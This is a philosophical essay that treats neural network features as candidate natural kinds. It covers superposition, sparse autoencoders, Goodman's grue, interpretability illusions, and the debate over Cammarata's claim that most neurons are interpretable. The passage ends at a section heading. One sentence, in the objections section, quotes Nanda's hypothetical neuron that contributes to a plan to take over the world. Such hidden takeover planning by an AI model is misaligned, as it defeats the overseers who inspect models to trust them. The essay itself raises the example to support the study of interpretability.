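# Natural kinds as a model for neural network features

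## What natural kinds are and what features are

A natural kind is a grouping that follows a division in the world itself and does not depend on the interests of whoever does the grouping. The chemical elements are the usual example. Philosophers often explain the idea with a comparison to butchery from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates praises the skill of dividing things by classes "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). The joints stand for real divisions between kinds, and a science that carves nature at its joints has classes that match those divisions.

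The essay *Plato's joints* (2008) observes that writers have stretched the metaphor of carving nature at its joints from electrons and species to care-giving and fear. The metaphor may not even hold for animals. The essay examines skeletons from the perspectives of a butcher and a biologist, and concludes that an animal's body has no single natural division into skeletal parts.

Gold is a natural kind. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and many of gold's other properties follow from that, including its density, melting point and resistance to tarnish. Someone who measures the melting point of one pure sample therefore knows it for all the others. Things that weigh under a kilogram, such as a sparrow, a teaspoon and a paperback, also share a real physical property, but almost nothing else follows from it, so sharing a property is not enough to make a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's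 *Natural Kinds* (2008) makes the same point using things with a mass of exactly one kilogram, and credits John Stuart Mill with an earlier version about white objects.

Realists hold that natural divisions exist and that successful sciences find at least some of them. Conventionalists hold that our choices and purposes determine the boundaries, so a botanist's classes are no more natural than a cook's. Pluralists such as the philosopher John Dupré hold that several classifications of the same things can cut across one another and all be real, as with the florist's lilies and the botanist's genus *Lilium*.

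### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Engineers decide how many neurons a layer has, but training sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples to improve the outputs, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

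A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron. A single neuron corresponds to the direction in which only its own weight is nonzero. The dot product measures how far an input lies along a direction by multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding the results. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a well-known example in which lists of numbers represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". One direction appears to correspond to gender and another to royalty.

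Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, use the word "feature" for a proposed unit of what a network represents or computes, though they disagree about its exact meaning. Some neurons seem to correspond to a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the same classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

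One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work even though the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions.

Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, and point the arrows at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

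$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of whichever features are present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow, and the ReLU then turns negative results into zero. Any two arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature interferes with the other two, but the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

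| Features present | Stored point | Raw readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. Two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel completely. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of inputs, only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one.

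Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this sort to see whether the arrangement arises without anyone designing it. It does. When features were common, a network kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them at overlapping angles, and the arrangements were often regular figures such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure of how much room a feature gets:

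$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $\hat W_i$ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. For A in the triangle, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so A has two-thirds of a dimension. B and C have the same share, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. This depends on the ReLU, because a network without it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

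The experimenters put the features into these networks' data themselves, so they could check their results against a known list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do lie in superposition, looking at neurons one by one will miss them. The tool that researchers have used most to get round this is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild the first model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, it approximates a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

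$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, each $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction in the present input (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training reduces both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the amounts $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The researcher sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher weight gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. Applied to the triangle, the autoencoder would receive only the pairs of stored numbers, not the features A, B and C. It would succeed if its dictionary came to contain the three arrows.

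An entry in the researcher's dictionary is called a latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers often prefer this word because "feature" already has several meanings. Calling an entry a latent leaves open whether it corresponds to anything the network itself uses.

Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 most closely. They judged its typical latent far easier to interpret than the typical neuron. But they had to choose the dictionary's size themselves, because nothing in the network obviously indicates the right number. The reconstructions are also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers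 replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Three questions about kinds

Someone who says that a network has a "dog feature" may be making any of three claims, and people often run them together.

The claim may be about the things a feature tracks, such as dogs. A feature can track a natural kind in the world, as a thermometer tracks temperature. Whether dogs are a natural kind is a question for biology and the philosophy of biology, and examining the network won't answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that species are natural kinds as somewhat controversial.

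The claim may instead be that the occasions on which a unit in the network (a neuron, a direction or a latent) is active form a kind within the network's computation. This is a separate question from whether dogs form a natural kind. A unit might be active on altars, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a class that reflects human interests, and its activity might still form a tight group with one cause and one effect inside the network. Conversely, gold could be a natural kind even if a network that recognises gold had no single unit for it.

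A further claim is that "feature" itself names a kind of thing, as "cell" does. A liver cell and a root cell differ in many ways, but both are cells, and biologists know a good deal about cells in general. Curve detectors, latents for Korean text and directions for gender might not all be examples of one kind of thing, even if each is a kind on its own. The dispute over what "feature" means bears directly on this question.

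Two neighbouring literatures draw parts of this distinction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* separates people's concepts of natural kinds from the natural kinds within cognition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as being a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the component the vehicle and the property it represents the content. In these terms, dogs belong with the content, and the occasions when the component is active belong with the vehicle.

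The central question is whether the inputs that activate a latent belong together, because much of interpretability relies on the answer. A researcher looks at a few dozen of these inputs, names the latent, and then uses the name to infer what the rest are like, which works only if the examined and unexamined inputs belong together.

Each member of the proposed kind is a single event in which the unit is active while the network processes one position in one input, such as one word of a sentence or one patch of a photograph. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, count a latent as active when its value is above zero, and the same rule suits a neuron with a ReLU. The value along a direction can in general also be negative, so someone has to choose a threshold. If a unit usually responds to dogs, the members are its activations,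 not dogs or pictures of dogs. They include any activation on a picture of a car, but a picture of a dog that leaves the unit at zero supplies none. Members can resemble each other in what the input contains, in how the earlier layers produced the activation, and in what the activation does to later layers and to the output. Researchers who talk about features hope that members alike in one of these respects are also alike in the other two.

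The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a natural kind can have man-made members, such as synthetic vitamin C, but leaves open whether a kind can be natural when all its members are artificial. This matters for neural networks because people build them. The problem seems manageable for neurons, since after training, the inputs that activate a given neuron do not depend on what anyone believes about it. It is harder for latents, because a latent exists only relative to a dictionary whose size and sparsity penalty a researcher chose. Conventionalism about kinds therefore seems more plausible for latents than for neurons.

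### Kinds in the interpretability literature

Interpretability researchers were using the language of kinds before philosophers took much interest. In 2020 Olah and colleagues modelled their programme on early cell biology. They quoted three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, beginning with the claim that the cell is the unit of structure in living things. They then proposed three of their own: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and noted that Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, had turned out to be badly wrong. If the claim about different networks were true in its strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". Such a table would make each feature a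 kind of its own, as gold is, whereas the comparison with cells makes "feature" the kind.

The vocabulary has since become more exact. In a review, Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Leask and colleagues define the ideal parts as canonical units, which would be unique (with no rival versions), complete (with no feature missing) and atomic (with no unit divisible into smaller ones). Their tests suggest that sparse autoencoders do not find such units, and the researchers are unsure whether any exist. Bricken and colleagues had earlier asked whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". In philosophical terms, this is a choice between realism and something close to conventionalism. They left the question open, but took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that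 features exist beyond any single model.

Williams and colleagues argue that this search relies on an assumption nobody has defended, that one list of features must be correct. Interpretability seeks explanations that show how the parts of a mechanism produce some behaviour through their organisation and their effects on one another. Biology has such explanations at many levels. One scientist studies organs, another studies cells, and a third studies the ion channels that let a single nerve cell fire. No single level is the real one, and which matters most depends largely on what the scientist wants to know. Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a network to be different. If they are right, some apparent failures are less serious than they seem. When a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several finer ones, researchers tend to see a problem because they assume that only one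 list can be correct. Without that assumption, the coarse list and the fine list may both be good, for different purposes. Decompositions should then be judged by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

A realist can easily accept part of this. Kinds often nest. Gold is a metal and can itself be divided into isotopes, yet nobody concludes that the elements are a convention. A coarse latent that splits neatly into finer ones may be no less real. It would be more troubling for the realist if two dictionaries for the same layer had groupings that overlapped without nesting and still did equally well at prediction and control. The argument from levels does not show that networks have such rival divisions, which only experiments can establish. The appeal to purposes does not fully support conventionalism either. A researcher's purpose determines which predictions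 matter, but whether they come true depends on the network. This puts Williams and colleagues closer to Dupré than to the conventionalists.

So a good deal depends on what, exactly, a grouping must do to count as a natural kind, and here philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six criteria and warns that some are contentious. Dupré rejects the requirement that kinds form a single hierarchy, and also the requirement that no smooth transition connect one kind with another. Other criteria are necessary without being sufficient, as the white objects show. Little published work applies criteria of this sort to neural networks, so the step from a philosopher's requirement to a particular experiment is an inference, and open to challenge. For the occasions on which a unit is active, the main requirements are these:

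- What holds of the occasions that researchers have examined should hold of those they have not.
- Some cause should keep the shared properties of the occasions together, so that their company is no accident.
- The grouping should be simple to state in the terms that the network's own operations favour.
- No rival grouping that cuts across this one should do the same work equally well.
- Other networks, trained separately, should arrive at the same grouping.
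- A gap should separate the occasions that belong from those that do not.

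## Groupings that support prediction

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the members of a real kind share an indefinite number of properties, most of which nobody could work out from the definition of the class. Chemists had already found many properties that all samples of sulphur share, for example, and Mill expected them to find more. White objects, by contrast, have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it.

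Mill also thought that these properties did not follow from one another, but physicists can now trace many of an element's properties to its atomic number. The open-endedness he described is better supported, because what researchers learn about some members of a kind keeps turning out to be true of the rest.

Mill was writing about substances and living things, so applying his idea to a neuron's activations is an inference. Because fixed weights connect a neuron to the next layer, each of its activations adds some multiple of the same list of numbers to that layer's input. Even a useless neuron's activations share this property, so it is no better evidence of a kind than whiteness is. The activations begin to look like a kind in Mill's sense only if they also share things that don't follow from the wiring, such as a common element in the inputs or a common effect on the final output.

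### Goodman's "grue"

Mill's account doesn't explain how anyone can tell, from a limited sample, which shared properties will go on being shared. Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this is harder than it looks. His argument, with a date filled in, goes like this:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. This seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green.
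2. Define a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2040 and it is blue.
3. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is therefore grue as well as green.
4. If observations support a generalisation simply by fitting it, they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green".
5. The two generalisations conflict over emeralds that stay in the ground until after 2040. One implies that they are green, the other that they are blue.

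Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as a trick word for having a date in its definition, because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before 2040 and to green things that no one examines before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if someone examines it before 2040, and otherwise bleen".

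Goodman called a category projectible if its observed members are a sound basis for predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" and "grue" fit the evidence equally well, so something other than fit has to make only "green" projectible. Goodman's answer was entrenchment, meaning that people have used "green" in many past predictions and have not used "grue".

A similar symmetry turns up in a recent paper on very small networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. The researchers call one handmade network monosemantic, meaning that each neuron stands for one thing, and another polysemantic. They add that the labels depend on which input features count as elementary, and that the labels would swap if someone rotated the input axes by 45 degrees. A single neuron is enough to see why. Let $x$ be a point's distance to the right and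 $y$ its distance upwards. A neuron that responds to $x+y$ looks like a mixture of "right" and "up". Now describe the same points with two new coordinates:

$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{y-x}{\sqrt2}$$

The neuron hasn't changed, but it now looks pure because it responds to $u$ alone. A neuron that responds to $x$ hasn't changed either, but it looked pure before and now looks like a mixture, because $x = (u-v)/\sqrt2$.

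### Quine's reply

W. V. Quine took up Goodman's problem in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He suggested that "green" is projectible because green things resemble one another. Grue things need not, since a green emerald and a blue one can both be grue. This leaves the problem of defining "similar", which is no easier than defining "kind", because any two objects share countless properties if invented properties count.

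Quine argued that people must be born with a standard of similarity. Someone who has learned that a red circle brings a reward will expect one from a pink ellipse sooner than from a blue triangle. Without such a standard, every new case would be equally similar to every old one, and nobody could learn from experience. Natural selection explains why the inborn standard works as well as it does, since animals whose expectations are usually wrong tend not to leave offspring.

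Science then revises the standard. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because that grouping supports more successful inductions. Quine also thought that a mature science eventually replaces the general notion of similarity with something more exact, as when chemists compare the composition of molecules.

Natural selection may have made people good at judging which berries are alike, but it did not prepare them to judge neurons in an image classifier. If a researcher sees nothing in common between two inputs, that is little evidence that the network groups them arbitrarily. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The inputs that activated it would look unrelated to a researcher who had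 never studied thermodynamics. For Quine, however, a new standard of similarity has to predict better than the old one, and making the inputs look alike is not enough to justify it.

### A test for features

These arguments suggest a test. A researcher describes some of the inputs that activate a unit, then uses the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other inputs. If the predictions succeed, the unit's activations are a candidate natural kind, but only a candidate, because Mill required many shared properties and such a test may check only one.

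*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives a stricter criterion for matching a neuron to a concept. A neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if it is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing its activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The neuron's effect on the output is then a second property to predict, in addition to its activation.

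Accuracy is a poor score for these predictions because most units are inactive most of the time. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of a million image patches. Someone who always predicts "inactive" will be right 99.9% of the time without knowing anything about the unit. Suppose also that a researcher's description fits 2,000 of the patches, and the unit is active on 800 of these. The description covers 80% of the activations, so most of them have something in common. But only 40% of the patches that fit the description activate the unit, so the description is too broad. Researchers need both figures because a narrow description can be right whenever it applies and still miss most of the activations.

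The common property may also lie in a unit's effect rather than its input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

### The interpretability illusion

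Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a clear failure of prediction in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers could often find a simple theme in the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but the same neuron could seem to have a different theme when they used another dataset. The same was true of combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, because any one collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They advised researchers to test a description on several datasets. Shone and Dunlap list the finding among the reasons the field moved away from neurons.

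In Goodman's terms, the first theme did not project, since it gave no basis for predicting what the neuron would do on other text. The neuron's behaviour has the form of "grue", with the dataset in place of the date, because it fits one theme on sentences from the first dataset and another on the rest. The result doesn't show whether the activations don't belong together at all or share something that neither theme captures. If they do share something, the researchers were using the wrong vocabulary.

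*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) provides a more recent, less clear-cut case. It re-examines a claim that small sets of neurons signal when a language model is about to give a false answer. The sets did predict such errors, and suppressing them changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the neurons selected depended partly on the subject matter, and none was selected in all three question-and-answer datasets. This may be partly because the selection procedure tends to choose only a few neurons from each group whose activity rises and falls together. The signal could therefore carry over to new questions even though the procedure does not consistently label the same neurons "hallucination neurons."

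Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a latent that researchers had interpreted as "God" might also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example of an apparently arbitrary mixture is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata, concluded that some neurons would not yield a single understandable concept, however seriously they were investigated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for arbitrary mixtures.

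He had seen the grid of images for this neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common and decided it was a V shape. In the same passage, quoted on the blog thezvi, he adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Press accounts list more images that activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* mentions V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and reports that neither a dobermann's face nor a snail's shell activates the neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* specifies the corner of the pool table and adds the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes have the opposite effect. In a network with ReLUs, they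 lower the sum from which the activation is computed, so they can cancel the effect of a V elsewhere in the patch.

These cases are useful where the old description and the new one disagree:

| Image | Prediction from "V shapes" | Prediction from "cats and cars" | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | active | active | active |
| Front of a car, at an angle | active | active | active |
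| V-shaped flame | active | inactive | active |
| Corner of a pool table | active | inactive | active |
| Nose of a bullet train | active | inactive | active |
| Fox's face | active | unclear | active |
| Dobermann's face | unclear | inactive | inactive |
| Snail's shell | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The flame, the pool table and the train support the V interpretation, because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have expected them to activate it. The fox is weaker evidence, since it looks like a cat. The word "V" is also vague enough that the dobermann could have passed as confirmation if it had activated the neuron, since its muzzle tapers and its ears may be pointed.

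Two details fit the new reading less well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description as "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". A pair of legs can form an upside-down V, but counting that as a V starts to adjust the description to fit the data. And according to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V in a flame does, "V shape" is only part of the description.

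### Discovered and invented similarities

People are good at finding something that a handful of objects have in common, which is the main reason to be careful with the V. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. The list looks arbitrary until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. This could be a real discovery, but it could also be luck, because eight objects are bound to share many properties and an ingenious person will eventually find one. The list alone doesn't show which it is, but testing the neuron on an Italian shotgun and a Belgian one of the same design could. If only the Italian one activates the neuron, the shotgun's origin matters.

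*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) uses controlled comparisons of this sort on language models. A neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside may combine two unrelated concepts, or it may just respond to the word "bank". To separate these explanations, Ait Hou and Hwa independently vary whether the word is the same and whether the meaning is the same, which gives four conditions.

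The same design would work for the cat and car neuron. The two factors would be whether the picture contains a V and whether it shows a cat or car. The flame and the pool table have a V but no cat or car. The most informative pictures would show cats and cars without a V, such as a cat curled up asleep or a car from the side. If the neuron responds to cats and cars only because of the V, these pictures should leave it inactive. If many of them activate it, the neuron also responds to cats and cars for some other reason.

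The flames test the description only if Cammarata settled on the V before finding that flames activated the neuron. If flames were among the images that suggested the V, they show only that the description fits. A researcher can remove this doubt by fixing the description in advance, letting someone else choose the new images and reporting all the results, including images that should have activated the neuron but didn't.

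Even then, researchers can choose images that favour their own view. Neuroscientists who study animals have the same problem. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be "a trap". Researchers pick the test pictures by intuition and may never show the cell what it responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce instead generate pictures with AI and adjust them according to the cell's responses. Applied to the InceptionV1 neuron, such a method should produce V shapes without anyone specifying them in advance.

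Researchers should also check how easily people find a theme where none exists. An interpreter could describe sets of images that activate random directions in the same layer, mixed with sets for real neurons. If the descriptions of the random directions predict new images just as well, a successful description is little evidence of anything particular to neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, includes random directions as a baseline and tests descriptions by using them to detect, simulate and produce activations.

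The essay has a better example of a discovered similarity than the V. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active mostly on the letters "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and, according to the extract on thezvi, they contained "pr" words. Translating the Bengali gave a similar result. He had therefore described the neuron before he could see that the odd cases fit the description. The Base64 strings are stronger evidence than the Bengali, because a translator can choose between several words, while a Base64 string decodes to only one result.

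### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Understanding one neuron well is little evidence of how many others are like it, so Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described earlier have only a positive end. In many newer language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, at least one of which can be negative, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two ends push later layers in opposite directions and may occur on quite different inputs. It is therefore reasonable to count poles, but this affects the result, because a neuron with unrelated meanings at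 its two ends counts as two poles with one meaning each.

In 2023, Cammarata worked on a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, that figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, counted whole neurons, and tested prediction. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activations on further text, and the score depended on how closely the guesses matched. The 90% rests instead on judging whether a pole has "one main job", meaning whether its activations seem to belong together, which is what a test of prediction is supposed to check.

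A second audit removes one of these differences by using the same model. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The gap must therefore come from better descriptions, a more lenient standard or both, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

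Other methods give different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions, then groups the conditions by meaning. Without its refinement step, the method found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller language model. This may still be consistent with one main job and its offshoots, because a method designed to find distinctions will find more groups than one designed to find a common theme. But the number of jobs a neuron has depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata accepts this, writing that the figures depend on where one sets the thresholds and that readers should treat them as a rough guide.

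He also calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire's business is interpretability, and the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. That interest doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but it makes replication by outsiders more valuable.

### Objections and replies

Some readers were enthusiastic about the essay. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

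Nanda argues that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that also contributes to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is active at the same time.

A simple calculation supports Nanda. If a fraction $p$ of a neuron's activations are exceptions to its description, the chance that a random sample of $n$ activations contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So a researcher who checks 3,000 random activations and finds no exceptions can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand are exceptions, but a neuron that is active billions of times could still have millions of them. Cammarata's essay partly answers this concern by arguing that as researchers explain more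 of a network, each explanation has to fit with those around it, so a hidden second role should become harder to miss. This is plausible for roles that use much of the surrounding circuitry, but less reassuring for the rare combinations Nanda has in mind.

Another objection is that understanding single neurons is not enough, because a full explanation must also cover how they connect into circuits. HeadTopics attributes this objection to Nanda, though other coverage attributes it to the researcher Jacob Hilton. The objection is a reason not to treat the audit as a measure of how well anyone understands Qwen3-32B. It is weaker against Cammarata's wider programme, which includes studying circuits. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he now cares less about what a neuron responds to than about what it lets through and keeps out.

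Nanda's most direct challenge is that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata counts this as growth into related territory, and the connection is easy to see once he explains it. But nobody who knew only that the neuron responded to "iy" would have predicted "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Relations that are visible only afterwards do little to support prediction unless researchers can say beforehand which ones to expect.

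Cammarata replies that it matters little whether such a neuron has one function or two. He thinks it matters far more why different things came to share the neuron.

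## Clusters of properties held together by a cause

A description that has predicted a neuron's behaviour so far could still fail on the next input. Knowing why the neuron responds as it does would give better grounds for trusting the description on untested inputs. Many philosophers likewise require that something explain why the members of a kind are alike.

The structure of the gold atom explains why gold's properties occur together. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (lectures he gave in 1970), and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), argued that kinds like gold have essences and that science discovers them. An essence is a property that every member of the kind has, that nothing else has, and that no member could lack. It also explains the kind's more familiar properties. Fool's gold is yellow and shiny, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur, so it was never gold,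 even when people thought it was. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and concluded that the liquid would not be water.

Kripke thought the same was true of tigers. An animal that looked exactly like a tiger but had the internal structure of a reptile would not be a tiger. Biologists can agree with this without believing that tigers have an essence. Suppose geneticists found a stretch of DNA that every living tiger has and no other animal has. If a mutation removed it from a cub of two tigers, the cub would still be a tiger. Such variation is not a defect, because natural selection depends on it. David Hull (1965) and Elliott Sober (1980) developed arguments of this sort, and most philosophers of biology have since given up looking for an essence inside the organism.

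### Boyd's homeostatic property clusters

Tigers still have a great deal in common, and a vet who has treated ten of them has a fair idea of what to expect from the next. Richard Boyd explained how this is possible without an essence. He called kinds of this sort homeostatic property clusters, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. His account, which he developed in papers between 1988 and 1999, goes roughly like this:

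1. A number of properties occur together far more often than chance would explain, though not in every case.
2. Something causes them to do so. Either some of the properties promote the others, or an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both.
3. The clustering has important effects, so a science that ignored it would miss explanations and predictions.
4. No single property is necessary for membership. A thing can lack some of the properties, and some of the mechanisms can be missing too.
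5. Research settles which properties and mechanisms matter most. A dictionary definition cannot.
6. The cluster can change over time and remain the same kind, as a species does when it evolves.

In tigers the cluster includes stripes, retractable claws, a certain arrangement of teeth and a habit of hunting alone. The mechanisms include interbreeding, which spreads genes through the population, a shared pattern of growth, which turns those genes into a body, and similar surroundings, which favour similar traits. A white tiger without stripes is still a tiger because it has most of the other properties and the same mechanisms produced them. Stripes alone don't make something a tiger if it lacks the other properties and the mechanisms.

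Boyd's account also offers an answer to Goodman that doesn't depend on which words people have used in the past. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and those traces will still be there in 2040. Nothing in an emerald ties its colour to the date somebody examines it, so no cause keeps grue things grue.

A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes share few visible properties, and in many species the males and females look quite different. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that an account based on similarity, like Boyd's, has trouble with such cases, because biologists group these animals into one species by how they are related. Boyd can reply that the cluster includes conditional properties, such as turning into a certain butterfly if the animal is a caterpillar. This reply works, but it means that the members of a kind needn't look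 alike at any given moment.

### Stability, causal nodes and human interests

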